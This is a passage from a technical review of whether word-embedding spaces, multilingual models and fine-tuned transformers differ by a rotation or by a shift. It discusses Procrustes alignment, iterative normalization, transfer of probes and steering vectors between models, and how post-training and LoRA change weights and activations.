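The eigenvalues depend only on the pattern of links, so two graphs with the same pattern have Δ = 0 whatever their coordinates. But different graphs can also share all their eigenvalues, so Δ = 0 doesn't prove that two graphs have the same pattern. *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard, 2020) uses a simpler measure, the correlation between the cosine similarities among words in one language and those among their translations in the other. It equals 1 for fully isomorphic spaces.

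By a strict test the assumption is false. Søgaard and colleagues drew ten samples of frequent English nouns, and in only one did the graph match that of the Spanish translations. A single changed neighbor is enough to fail this test, so Δ is more useful. Across eight language pairs, it tracked the accuracy of the dictionary-free method with a correlation of about 0.89 in strength. Six of the pairs show the pattern:

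| Pair | Accuracy with no dictionary | Accuracy with identically spelled words as the dictionary | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% | 2.07 |
| English–Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% | 2.56 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% | 3.27 |
| English–Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% | 5.01 |
| English–Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% | 6.61 |
| English–Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% | 7.33 |

The zeros understate how well a rotation could fit these languages. When Søgaard and colleagues started from words spelled the same in both languages, the Procrustes fit translated 28% to 43% of the test words for the three lowest-scoring pairs. Even without a dictionary, about one run in ten for these languages matched the Turkish score of 33%. A usable rotation therefore existed, but the search usually missed it. The best available rotation still fitted Finnish much less well than Spanish, translating 28% of the test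 words compared with 82%.

Differences in training could make alignment fail even for an easy language pair. For English and Spanish, the dictionary-free method worked when both sets of vectors came from parliamentary debates, both from medical documents or both from Wikipedia, but accuracy fell to nearly zero when the sources differed. Accuracy also fell from 81.9% to zero when Søgaard and colleagues kept the Wikipedia text but trained the Spanish vectors with CBOW, a close relative of skip-gram that predicts a word from its neighbors.

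A rotation can align two languages poorly even when it is learned from a dictionary. In *On the Robustness of Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Cross-lingual Word Embedding Learning*, Doval, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2019) gave 8,000 word pairs to the software of Conneau and colleagues. English-to-Spanish accuracy was 39.1% with vectors from Wikipedia and 8.1% with vectors from Twitter, and for Finnish it fell from 19.5% to 0.6%. (The Twitter collections were also smaller and their vectors had fewer dimensions, so informal language explains only part of the drop.) Doval and colleagues then adjusted the spaces with an unrestricted linear map after the rotation. With vectors from general web text and another alignment program, this raised accuracy from 18.9% to 22.3% for Finnish and from 14.6% to 18.2% for Russian, but made no difference for Spanish. For Finnish and Russian, which are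 more distant from English, part of the mismatch was therefore a stretch or shear that a rotation cannot correct.

### Is the language to blame, or the training?

Finnish differs from English in its grammar, but its Wikipedia is also much smaller than the Spanish one. To separate the effects of grammar and data size, Vulić and colleagues trained Spanish vectors on small samples. They scored translations by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a correct first choice, 1/2 for a correct second choice, and so on. With vectors trained on each full Wikipedia, Spanish scored 0.572 against English, and Quechua, an Indigenous language of the Andes, scored 0.066. With random samples of equal size, about 400,000 tokens, Spanish was as hard to align as Quechua, scoring 0.037 to Quechua's 0.054.

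They also aligned English with English. A rotation matched every frequent word to itself only when the smaller training set had at least a million sentences, and rarer words needed five million. Most small languages have less text than that on Wikipedia. So two spaces for the same language can fail to match because one has had too little training.

Language differences did have some effect. The gap between the Spanish and Basque scores was 0.291 with full data, and it was still 0.129 after Vulić and colleagues matched the amount and topics of the text and reduced words to their dictionary forms. The gap narrowed mostly because the Spanish score fell from 0.757 to 0.533.

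In *Analyzing the Limitations of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Mappings*, Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues (2019) tested whether training the languages separately caused the problem. Using the same translated texts, they either trained each language alone and then mapped the vectors together, or trained both languages at once, using each word's vector to predict the neighbors of both the word and its translation. For Finnish and English, joint training scored 65.2% and mapping scored 26.3%. Their version of Δ was 28.9 with joint training and 115.9 with mapping. The gap was small for German, where joint training scored 70.6% (Δ = 32.8) and mapping scored 65.3% (Δ = 39.4).

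The joint method's advantage isn't surprising, because it used word-by-word alignments during training, which directly encourages the two spaces to match. But the experiment does show that Finnish words can have nearly the same arrangement as English ones. Two spaces trained separately can contain much the same information without being rotations of each other.

### Why removing the mean helped

One cause of poor alignment turned out to be quite simple. Suppose a rotation W maps every word's vector exactly onto its translation, so that zᵢ = Wxᵢ. Averaging over all the words gives z̄ = Wx̄. Since W preserves lengths, it follows that

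‖z̄‖ = ‖x̄‖.

*Are Girls Neko or Shōjo?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) used this argument to prove that a rotation can perfectly align two languages' embeddings only if their mean vectors have the same length and each word's vector is as long as its translation's.

For example, suppose two English words sit at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and their translations sit at (3, 1) and (3, −1). The two sets differ only by a shift of (2, 0). But the English vectors have length √2 and their translations have length √10, so no rotation about the origin can map one set onto the other. Subtracting each set's mean turns both into (0, 1) and (0, −1), so they match without any rotation.

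The remedy that Zhang and colleagues proposed, iterative normalization, processes each language separately before the fit:

1. Divide every vector by its length.
2. Subtract the mean of the resulting vectors from each of them.
3. Repeat both steps (they used five rounds).

The steps must be repeated because each partly undoes the other. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) all have length 1, and their mean is (0, 0.33). Subtracting the mean changes their lengths to 1.05, 0.67 and 1.05. Restoring length 1 moves the mean away from zero again, but only to (0, 0.12). With more rounds, the vectors get closer to having both length 1 and a mean of zero. Zhang and colleagues proved that the process converges as long as no vector becomes zero along the way.

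With a 5,000-word dictionary and a Procrustes fit, the accuracies from English were:

| Target language | Original vectors | Centered once, then set to length 1 | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 1.7% | 12.3% | 44.3% |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 41.1% | 44.2% |
| Hindi | 33.3% | 34.0% | 36.7% |
| German | 73.5% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Spanish | 81.4% | 81.3% | 81.5% |

Five rounds raised accuracy for Japanese from almost nothing to the level of Chinese, which was still far below German and Spanish. Accuracy for Spanish hardly rose. The lengths and means of the word vectors therefore explain much of the rotation's failure on Japanese, but not all of it.

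Five rounds may not be necessary, because Vulić and colleagues got nearly the same results by setting vector lengths to 1, centering once, and setting lengths to 1 again. The single round that Zhang and colleagues tested centered the vectors first, when a few very long ones could still dominate the mean. This may be why it did so much worse on Japanese.

So the method that made rotations work best across languages wasn't purely a rotation, because it first rescaled each vector and subtracted a different mean for each language. The rescaling also changes the arrangement of points that the rotation must match. In the three-vector example, the points start as the corners of a right triangle and end as those of an equilateral one. A good fit afterward therefore doesn't prove that the original spaces differed only by a rotation and a shift. In this case the distortion seems to have been mild,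 since the English vectors agreed with human ratings of word similarity about as well as before.

The mean matters even more for vectors taken from transformers. In *Cross-Lingual BERT Contextual Embedding Space Mapping with Isotropic and Isometric Conditions*, Xu and Koehn (2021) used separate single-language versions of BERT, an early transformer, and averaged each word's activations over its occurrences in translated texts. Randomly chosen pairs of words had an average cosine similarity of 0.45 in the English model and 0.71 in the German one, a sign of a large common mean. Iterative normalization brought both figures below 0.01. The correlation measure of isomorphism rose from 0.70 to 0.76 for German and from 0.67 to 0.80 for Arabic, but translation accuracy improved by only about one point, to 86.3% for German and 80.7% for Arabic. Nearest-neighbor lookup can apparently succeed even when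 the two arrangements differ considerably, so a high translation score is weak evidence that a rotation fits.

### Are languages inside one model offset or rotated?

These rotations all aligned spaces that were trained separately, so their orientations were arbitrary relative to each other. Languages inside one multilingual model share the same weights and coordinates, so the main reason to expect a rotation between them doesn't apply.

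Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, examined 88 languages in XLM-R, a transformer trained to fill in missing words in 100 languages. For each language they computed the mean activation and the directions along which activations varied most, typically 335 of 768. They projected one language's activations onto another's subspace and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Predictions became much worse when they used the other language's mean, but moderately worse in the middle layers when they kept the original mean and used only the other language's directions. The languages therefore vary along similar directions but around different means.

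Chang and colleagues measured the remaining difference by comparing the languages' covariance matrices, which describe how far activations spread in each direction around the mean. In layers 6 to 11, the average difference between two languages was equivalent to a rotation of less than five degrees, or to stretching or shrinking every axis by a factor of less than 1.6. These are two ways to express the same distance, so the result doesn't show that the difference is a rotation. The difference is also larger than "five degrees" suggests, because when activations spread much further in some directions than in others, even a slight rotation greatly changes the spread in the narrow directions.

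Comparing covariances can also miss some rotations. If a cloud of points is equally wide in two directions, rotating it in the plane of those directions moves the points but leaves the covariance unchanged. Detecting such a rotation requires sentences paired with their translations, which Chang and colleagues didn't use.

Adding the difference between two languages' means, μ_B − μ_A, made XLM-R predict many more words of language B. When the activations were also replaced with B's mean along the directions outside B's subspace, the share of predictions from B's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%, and the share from A's fell from 75% to 21%. These figures are averages over interventions at single layers. Much of a language's identity thus lies in its mean, though adding the difference in means did not fully convert one language into another.

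*Linear Cross-Lingual Mapping of Sentence Embeddings* (Vasilyev, Isono and Bohannon, 2023) used a model that gives each sentence a single vector and already places translations close together. For each of 12 languages, it fitted an affine map, Ae + b, from the vector e of an English sentence to the vector of its translation. If A is orthogonal up to an overall scale, its columns are at right angles and equal in length. The average absolute cosine between pairs of columns was 0.004 for Spanish, 0.019 for German, 0.032 for Japanese, 0.059 for Esperanto and 0.204 for Berber. The column lengths varied by 0.5% for Spanish and 34% for Berber.

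A could be almost orthogonal because Spanish differs from English by a rotation and a shift, or because A is close to the identity matrix, which is also orthogonal. The second could happen in a model that already puts translations near each other, and the angles between A's columns can't distinguish the two cases. The map's benefit was also modest. On new sentences in six European languages, the average distance between translations was 8% to 15% larger before the map than after it.

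The fitted matrix also depended on the texts. When Vasilyev and colleagues replaced everyday sentences with United Nations documents, keeping the same model and languages, the average cosine between columns rose from 0.018 to 0.404 for Russian and from 0.019 to 0.144 for French. Formal documents may cover too few kinds of sentence to determine the whole matrix, or the relation between the languages may itself differ by subject. Either way, a matrix fitted to one kind of text doesn't reliably describe the difference between two languages.

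More recent methods for steering large language models treat a language as an offset. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) averages each language's activations over texts with the same content, then subtracts the mean across all the languages. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) compares each of 11 languages with the average of the other ten. Such vectors seem to capture real relationships between languages, since *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) found that vectors from the same language family correlate at the layers chosen for steering. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) added such offsets to three models and, in tests covering 19 languages, improved their accuracy at learning a task from examples in the prompt. Some vectors also transferred to related languages.

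Like any steering result, this success doesn't rule out a rotation. Many of the methods also don't test the exact offset that was measured. *LangFIR* (2026) and *Want Better Synthetic Data?* rescale each vector to a standard length and then set its strength separately. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares several ways to choose the direction, including differences in means and the weights of trained probes, but the direction that steers best may not best describe how the languages differ.

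The fact-checking experiments of Ahmad and colleagues remain the most direct comparison, because both a shift and a rotation were fitted to the same translated claims. The rotation alone recovered more of the improvement. This appears to conflict with the small differences that Chang and colleagues found in XLM-R. The models and tasks were different, but the conflict could also arise because comparing covariances can miss a rotation that leaves the overall spread of activations almost unchanged, while translated claims can reveal it.

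## Are two versions of one model related by a rotation, as two languages are?

Rotations could match English words with Spanish ones partly because training word vectors doesn't fix the orientation of the space. The same is true of transformers, so two models trained separately can differ by a large rotation that doesn't affect their behavior. A fine-tuned model, however, starts from the original model's weights and therefore from the same coordinates.

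### A rotation that changes nothing

Write one step of a transformer as

h′ = h + W_out f(W_in Norm(h)).

Here W_in reads from the residual stream, f is everything the layer does in between, and W_out writes the result back. For any rotation R, we can multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by R, so that W_out becomes R W_out, and every matrix that reads from it by Rᵀ, so that W_in becomes W_in Rᵀ. The matrices that write to the stream include the one that supplies each token's first vector, and those that read from it include the one that turns the last vector into predictions.

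Each token's first vector is now Rh instead of h, so the first layer adds

R W_out f(W_in Rᵀ Norm(Rh)).

Norm divides a vector by its overall size, which a rotation preserves, so Norm(Rh) = R Norm(h). Inside the brackets, Rᵀ and R cancel, so f receives the same input as before and the stream becomes Rh + R W_out f(W_in Norm(h)) = Rh′. (In attention, f also uses the vectors of earlier tokens, whose rotations cancel in the same way.) The same argument applies at every layer. The last matrix that reads the stream cancels the final R, so the model's predictions stay the same even though every vector in the stream is rotated.

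Normalization usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. A rotation mixes coordinates with different gains, so the argument first requires multiplying the gains into the matrices applied to the normalized vector, as McCann does. This doesn't change the model's outputs.

A rotation therefore affects behavior only if some of the later weights aren't rotated to match. Suppose fine-tuning rotated the activations after layer 12 by R. The model would behave as before if fine-tuning also rotated all the later weights to match, but if it left them unchanged, the later layers would receive rotated input and compute something different. A Procrustes fit to the activations after layer 12 gives the same R in both cases, so it can't distinguish a new persona from a new set of coordinates.

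A shift v generally can't be made harmless in this way. Norm divides h + v by a size that depends on both h and v, so no fixed correction to the readers can cancel v exactly for every input.

The same symmetry suggests what to expect from fine-tuning. All rotated copies of a model have the same loss (the error that training reduces), so the loss is flat along any path that only changes coordinates. Its gradient has no component along such a path, and gradient descent with small steps doesn't move the model that way. Separately trained models start in unrelated orientations, and nothing brings them together. A fine-tuned model starts in its parent's orientation and should mostly keep it. (Common optimizers rescale each weight's step separately, which breaks the argument somewhat, so some drift is still possible.)

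### Copies trained from different random starts

McCann's nine copies of Pythia-70m are a good test of the first half of this prediction. The model's residual stream has 512 dimensions. McCann fitted a rotation between the first copy and each of the other eight at seven points in the network, which gave 56 rotations. The distance of a rotation from the identity satisfies

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R),

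and the trace of a random rotation is close to zero, so in 512 dimensions a random rotation lies at a distance of about √1024 = 32. The 56 fitted rotations had an average distance of 31.99. The angles by which they turned their planes also followed the distribution expected of random rotations.

This is strong evidence that the copies use unrelated coordinates. It doesn't show that they match once rotated, because a Procrustes fit between two unrelated sets of points would also give a random-looking R. The evidence for a match comes from the sparse autoencoders. McCann scored them by explained variance, which is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the activations, so always guessing the mean would score 0. The table also includes a toy transformer with 104,448 parameters, which McCann trained to track nested brackets, and two comparisons between checkpoints of a single training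 run.

| Pair | Explained variance without rotation | After one rotation | Distance from identity (random rotation = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, separate copies | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Toy model, separate copies | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.95 to 0.99 |
| Pythia-70m, steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one run | −0.86 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Toy model, steps 30,000 and 58,000 of one run | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.26 to 0.92 |

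A score of −2.11 means the autoencoder's squared error was about three times the variance of the activations. A single rotation recovered most of the lost score. McCann got closest to the autoencoder's original score, within 0.025, in toy models that shared their input and output weights.

High explained variance is a fairly lenient test, though. In those toy models, the autoencoder also scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations, so a rotation that only lined up the covariances would have recovered most of the score. McCann used a stricter test, which checked whether a given feature was active on the same tokens in two copies. In Pythia, the average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, while a perfect match would be near 1. A rotation therefore accounts for a good part of the correspondence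 between copies but leaves a lot unexplained.

One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. When McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia copy, at least 99% of the features in the middle layers had a counterpart in the other copy with a similar output direction, and the average cosine of the best match was 0.91 to 0.93. If a random rotation had scrambled those directions, the best match among about 4,000 features would have a cosine of about 0.16. McCann concludes that this measure of similarity is misleading. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why the values are so high. Perhaps the autoencoders started from the same random weights and stayed close to them. This puzzle doesn't affect the 56 fitted rotations, because they don't depend on the autoencoders.

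McCann also applied steering vectors from the first copy to the other copies without rotating them. The vectors changed the other copies' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the first copy's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the measure is the divergence between two sets of predictions, which is never negative. It can show that a vector disrupted a model, but not that it pushed the predictions in the wrong direction. Murphy and Brostow's work is better evidence that a rotation can transfer a steering vector from one model to another, because they successfully steered with rotated vectors between models of different families, which McCann didn't try.

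Pythia-70m is tiny by current standards, and McCann leaves models above 10 billion parameters as an open question. Differences in design may matter as much as size. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) paired five larger "teacher" models with four smaller "students". They fitted maps from each teacher's activations to each student's, using questions that test for common misconceptions. On held-out questions, with activations taken three quarters of the way through both models, an affine map explained 34% of the variance on average. A rotation scored −0.557, worse than an affine map fitted to shuffled pairs (−0.274). On arithmetic problems, the rotation scored −1.290.

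Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the spaces are "affinely compatible but not rotationally compatible". But their comparison put the rotation at a disadvantage, because it allowed the rotation neither a shift nor a scale factor. An affine map can also shrink its predictions toward the mean when the match is uncertain, while a rotation preserves every vector's length. A rotation between unrelated activations would score about −1 even if both models had the same mean and spread, so the shuffled affine map isn't the right baseline for the rotation.

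Armstrong and colleagues' affine maps didn't generalize well either. A map fitted on the misconception questions scored −3.83 on average when they applied it to arithmetic. If one fixed map related two models, it should hold for every subject. But they had only about 570 questions to fit it on, fewer than the number of dimensions in the activations, so the maps may have been wrong in directions those questions didn't cover.

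### Probes and steering vectors move by different rules

Even with a good map between two models, how to transfer a direction from one to the other depends on what the direction is used for. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) give the two rules in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. Suppose that an activation h in the first model corresponds to Mh + b in the second, and an activation g in the second corresponds to Ng + c in the first.

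A steering vector δ changes h to h + δ. In the second model this becomes M(h + δ) + b, which differs from Mh + b by Mδ. Multiplying the steering vector by the forward map M therefore converts it to the second model's coordinates.

A probe w gives an activation the score w·h. To score g with the same probe, first map it back:

w·(Ng + c) = (Nᵀw)·g + w·c.

The probe therefore moves by Nᵀ, the transpose of the reverse map. The constant w·c only changes the threshold.

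If N exactly undoes M, the two rules agree for every direction only when Nᵀ = M. Then MᵀM = I, so M is a rotation. If M combines a rotation with uniform scaling, the rules still give the same direction but different lengths. Other maps can make the directions differ too. Suppose M doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone. The direction (1, 1) then becomes (2, 1) as a steering vector but (½, 1) as a probe. The activation (3, 4) scores 7 with the original probe (1, 1). Its counterpart (6, 4) also scores 7 with (½, 1), but would score 16 with (2, 1).

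Sadeghi and Becker tested the rules on three instruction-tuned models from different families (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B). They fitted affine maps between the models on 12,800 neutral texts, then transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment from each model to each of the others, which gave 12 cases. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. For steering, they used difference-in-means vectors at strengths chosen to disturb unrelated text equally. Transferred vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector. In 11 of the 12 cases, this was a smaller share than the probe kept.

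The gap between the probes and the steering vectors is probably smaller than it looks. A probe that separates two classes almost perfectly can get noticeably worse before its score falls much. On a scale that corrects for this, the probes kept 65% to 79% of their original performance and beat the steering vectors in 9 of 12 cases. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts much worse than the neutral ones, so they may have caused some of the loss in steering. The 12 cases come from only three models.

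Using the right rule mattered a great deal when Gemma was involved. Probes carried into Gemma by the steering rule kept between −10% and 17% of their above-chance performance, compared with 86% to 91% under the probe rule. Between Llama and Qwen, the wrong rule reduced performance much less. The two rules would agree if the models were related by a rotation, so the relation between Gemma and the other two must involve a lot of stretching, unless errors in the fitted maps explain the difference.

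Nevertheless, a rotation transferred most probes well. Sadeghi and Becker fitted one to representations of the same neutral texts after centering them. In 10 of the 12 cases, the transferred probes kept 80% to 95% of their above-chance performance, about the same as with the affine maps. The exceptions were the two sentiment probes transferred into Gemma, which kept 57% and 76%. This result is more favorable to rotations than Armstrong and colleagues' result, but the tests differed. Sadeghi and Becker used far more texts and removed the means. They also measured probe performance, which depends only on ranking examples correctly along one direction, whereas Armstrong and colleagues measured explained variance, which counts errors in all directions. Sadeghi and Becker didn't try steering with the rotation.

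They also found that two sentiment vectors carried into Gemma had 72% and 70% of the steering effect of Gemma's own sentiment vector, even though their cosines with it were −0.17 and −0.02. Most of the length of Gemma's own vector apparently lies along directions unrelated to sentiment. A large angle between two models' vectors for the same concept is therefore weak evidence that one model's vector will fail to steer the other.

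### Base models and their post-trained versions

These comparisons involve models that never shared any weights. The checkpoints in McCann's table are closer to fine-tuning, because the later model was trained from the earlier one's weights. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a Pythia run, the fitted rotation was a distance of 16.81 from the identity. By the trace formula, the average cosine between a coordinate direction and its rotated version was 0.72, or about 44 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for unrelated models. That is a large rotation, but the interval covers 98% of the training run. Rotating the activations raised explained variance to 0.73, well short of the 0.91 that the autoencoder scored on the checkpoint it was trained on. These results come from a single pair of checkpoints at a single layer.

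The toy model's checkpoints show that the size of a fitted rotation can be misleading. At the model's input, the fitted rotation R was almost as far from the identity as a random one (10.4 compared with 11.3), even though the autoencoder worked well there without any rotation. The model has only nine meaningful tokens, so its input vectors probably fill just a few of the 64 dimensions, which would leave the rest of R undetermined.

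For fine-tuning, McCann cites a 2024 finding by Kissane and colleagues that sparse autoencoders usually transfer between base models and their chat versions with only light retraining. McCann considers this consistent with a small rotation and likens it to the rotation in the Pythia run. But the rotation in fine-tuning is probably much smaller, because the Pythia autoencoder failed on the other checkpoint until McCann rotated the activations.

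The most direct comparison of parent and child models comes from Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*. They examined two successive stages in the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the first, developers trained a mathematics model on reasoning written by a stronger model, which is a form of supervised fine-tuning. In the second, they trained the result at length with reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that a program could check. Chan and colleagues recorded activations for every token at every layer and compared the models in several ways:

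- They correlated each coordinate in the parent with the same coordinate in the child.
- They fitted a rotation and checked whether each row of the matrix had one large entry or many small ones.
- They calculated linear CKA, which compares the models' tables of dot products after centering. It equals 1 if the activations differ only by a rotation, a shift and an overall scale.
- They counted how many of each token's nearest neighbors, by cosine similarity, stayed the same.

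After supervised fine-tuning, the coordinates correlated only weakly and the fitted rotation R mixed many of them together. A rotation of the space could explain both results, but not the accompanying drop in linear CKA, which rotations and shifts leave unchanged. On average, fewer than one of a token's five nearest neighbors stayed the same. The change therefore included a substantial rearrangement of the activations, and R may be dense only because no rotation fits well.

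Reinforcement learning gave nearly the opposite result. CKA stayed high, each coordinate remained much more strongly correlated with itself, and the fitted matrix R was close to one that only reorders coordinates. The strong correlations suggest that R was close to the identity matrix, which leaves even the order unchanged, so the representations seem to have changed little. Even so, only two or three of each token's five nearest neighbors were the same as before. A rotation would have kept all five, but a shift could have changed some of them because cosine similarity depends on where the origin is.

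Chan and colleagues also trained text classifiers on each parent model and applied them unchanged to its child. The classifiers transferred better after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, as the geometry would suggest. The researchers then took the parent and child from the reinforcement-learning stage and trained both as text-embedding models with the same recipe. This made the two models' coordinates more alike again, so some of the coordinate drift is reversible, but it didn't make their neighborhoods more alike.

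Tsatsos's experiments left open whether the safety and control directions all turned because the whole space had rotated. The lower CKA in a model also trained on a stronger model's reasoning suggests many separate changes instead. This doesn't conflict with Nakamura's finding that a shared shift made up most of the change in three chat models, because Chan and colleagues didn't measure the size of any shift.

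The best case for a rotation among related models comes from model merging, which combines several fine-tuned versions of one parent by adding up their weight changes. The merged model often classifies badly. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MOMA*, found that a simple nearest-neighbor method could recover most of the accuracy from the merged model's activations, so the activations still separated the classes. The model classified badly because each task's classifier, trained on one fine-tuned model, no longer lined up with the activations.

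Kong and colleagues fitted a nearly orthogonal matrix A that moved the merged model's activations g toward those of each fine-tuned model. A classifier with weights w uses only the dot product w·(Ag), which equals (Aᵀw)·g. They could therefore rotate the classifier instead of the activations, which adds no computation when the model runs. This is the change of coordinates from the derivation, applied to a single classifier.

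| Method | Eight image tasks | Five text tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Merged model | 69.1% | 64.3% |
| With a rotation | 76.4% | 72.3% |
| With a rotation and some weight changes masked out | 88.2% | 76.3% |
| With any linear map and the same kind of masking | 89.9% | 76.5% |
| Separate fine-tuned models | 90.5% | 76.3% |

Kong and colleagues describe the misalignment as predominantly orthogonal. The table supports this better for text than for images, because the rotation alone closed two thirds of the gap to the fine-tuned models on the text tasks but only a third on the image tasks. The rest of the improvement came from changing the merged weights. They fitted the maps on unlabeled examples from the test sets, so the scores aren't fully held out. With a tenth of those examples, the image score was 83.2%.

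They also didn't test a shift alone. Merging adds the changes from every task to one model, which could easily shift its mean activation, and a rotation about the origin can have a similar effect. Their models were image and text classifiers, so the result may not hold for a language model that generates text in a persona.

### Why turned weights need not mean turned activations

Several studies report rotations in the weights of post-trained models, but such rotations don't imply that the activations have rotated too.

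He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, took the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ of each weight matrix before and after post-training. The columns of V are the input directions that the matrix responds to, the columns of U are the output directions it produces, and Σ holds the strength of each pairing. Post-training multiplied the strengths by a nearly uniform factor α. It also mixed the columns of U and V by almost the same orthogonal matrix Q:

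W_post ≈ (UQ)(αΣ)(VQ)ᵀ.

To test whether the match mattered, He and Cao restored the original V in all the attention matrices but kept the new U. An instruction-tuned model that had solved 85.1% of a set of grade-school math problems then solved none. When they instead rebuilt V with the Q calculated from U, the model solved 84.5%. They conclude that the coordinated rotation is central to what a model learns in post-training.

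There is a simpler explanation for much of this pattern. Suppose training changes W by a small amount ΔW, and let E = UᵀΔWV. To first order, the angles by which singular vectors i and j mix are

left: (σⱼEᵢⱼ + σᵢEⱼᵢ) / (σⱼ² − σᵢ²)

right: (σᵢEᵢⱼ + σⱼEⱼᵢ) / (σⱼ² − σᵢ²)

where σᵢ and σⱼ are their strengths. When the strengths are nearly equal, the two numerators are nearly equal and the shared denominator is close to zero. Both sides then turn a long way, by almost the same angle, even though the matrix has hardly changed.

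For example, take a 2 × 2 matrix with 1.01 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and change the upper-right entry from 0 to 0.01. The left singular vectors turn by 22.4 degrees and the right ones by 22.6, but no output changes by more than about 1% of its length. Large weight matrices have thousands of singular values, many of them close together, so a small update can easily mix their vectors in this way.

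The collapse in He and Cao's experiment also fits this account. Combining the new U with the old V pairs output directions with the wrong input directions, which would scramble the matrix even if the mixing reflected nothing the model had learned. He and Cao also found that the match between the two sides disappeared when they compared the base model with a model of the same design pretrained on different data. We would expect this if the match comes from small changes, because two separately pretrained models differ a lot.

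A pure change of coordinates would change the weights differently. It would multiply every writer by the same R, which turns only the writer's output directions, from U to RU, and every reader by Rᵀ, which turns only the reader's input directions, from V to RV. Only the side facing the residual stream would turn. He and Cao found that both sides turn, and they calculated a separate Q for each matrix, so their result isn't evidence that post-training rotates the coordinates of the residual stream.

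Even rotating one matrix's outputs wouldn't rotate the activations. If a layer adds u to the activation h, and training rotates u to Ru, the new activation is h + Ru, where h still comes unchanged from the earlier layers. The difference, Ru − u, depends on the input, and it would be a translation only if u were the same for every token.

Limiting the rotation of weights can still be useful. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds the penalty

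λ‖Uₖᵀ(W − W₀)Vₖ‖²

to the training loss. W₀ is the original weight matrix, and Uₖ and Vₖ hold its k strongest singular vectors, with k = 768 in the main experiments. The penalty discourages changes in how the strongest input directions connect to the strongest output directions, while other changes to the matrix remain free.

The researchers fine-tuned three models on mathematics with and without the penalty. Average mathematics scores were 0.3 to 1.4 points higher with the penalty than without it. On six tests outside mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B fell from 47.3 to 41.1 without the penalty and to 42.8 with it. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 54.1 to 52.7 without the penalty and to 53.4 with it. Llama-3.1-8B improved by nearly the same amount either way. The benefit is modest, and rotation may not fully explain it, because the penalty also resists changes in the strengths of the protected directions.

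The penalized models' strongest singular vectors turned less, and their activations stayed closer to those of the original models. But *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* measures how far the activations drifted by the movement of their mean. This shows a smaller translation of the activations, which could occur with or without a smaller rotation.

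## Can one added vector reproduce what training does to a persona?

Fine-tuning can move the mean of a model's activations, but this doesn't prove a translation, because a rotation can also move the mean. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) makes the boldest claim for translation, that fine-tuning is "literally equivalent to steering" if it adds a constant vector to the residual stream along a persona direction the model already has.

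Whether fine-tuning adds a vector to the model's activations is a separate question from whether steering works. Let h₀(x) be the original model's activation at a given layer for an input x, and h₁(x) the fine-tuned model's. A vector suffices if adding it to h₀ makes the original model behave like the fine-tuned one. Training added a vector v if h₁(x) = h₀(x) + v for every x. If the later layers haven't changed, any vector that training added will also suffice. But a vector can suffice without being one that training added, because behavior may depend on only a few of the thousands of dimensions, and many different vectors could produce the same answers.

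To test what training did, let Δ(x) = h₁(x) − h₀(x) and calculate the share of the squared movement that a single shift accounts for:

‖mean of Δ‖² / mean of ‖Δ‖²

The share is 1 if every input moves by the same vector, and about 1/n if n inputs move in unrelated directions. Most experiments have measured behavior rather than this share.

### How a weight update can act as a constant vector

Steering is equivalent to changing a bias, the constant that some layers add after multiplying by a weight matrix. *Why Steering Works* (2026) writes a steered layer as Wh + b + mv, where v is the steering vector and m its strength, so replacing b with b + mv has the same effect. LoRA normally changes only W. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) points out that changing W can't add a constant offset, so LoRA can only approximate one.

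The approximation can be good, though. At rank one, the matrices in LoRA's added vector, BAx, are a single column b and a single row a, so the vector is (a·x)b. Write the input as x = m + c, where m is the mean of all inputs and c is what is particular to one token. Then

(a·x)b = (a·m)b + (a·c)b.

If a·m is much larger than a·c for typical tokens, every token receives nearly the same vector, (a·m)b.

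For example, suppose two tokens have the inputs (10, 1) and (10, −1). If a = (1, 0), then a·x is 10 for both tokens, so the update adds 10b to each, which is a translation. If a = (0, 1), the update adds b to the first token and −b to the second, moving them in opposite directions.

At higher ranks, the constant part is BAm and the rest is BAc, which can point in as many independent directions as the rank allows.

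Changing the matrix that writes a layer's output affects only what that layer adds to the residual stream, while post-layer steering acts on the whole stream. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) uses this difference to prove that weight updates and steering can express different functions, and finds that training both together works better than training either alone.

### Constant vectors in out-of-context reasoning

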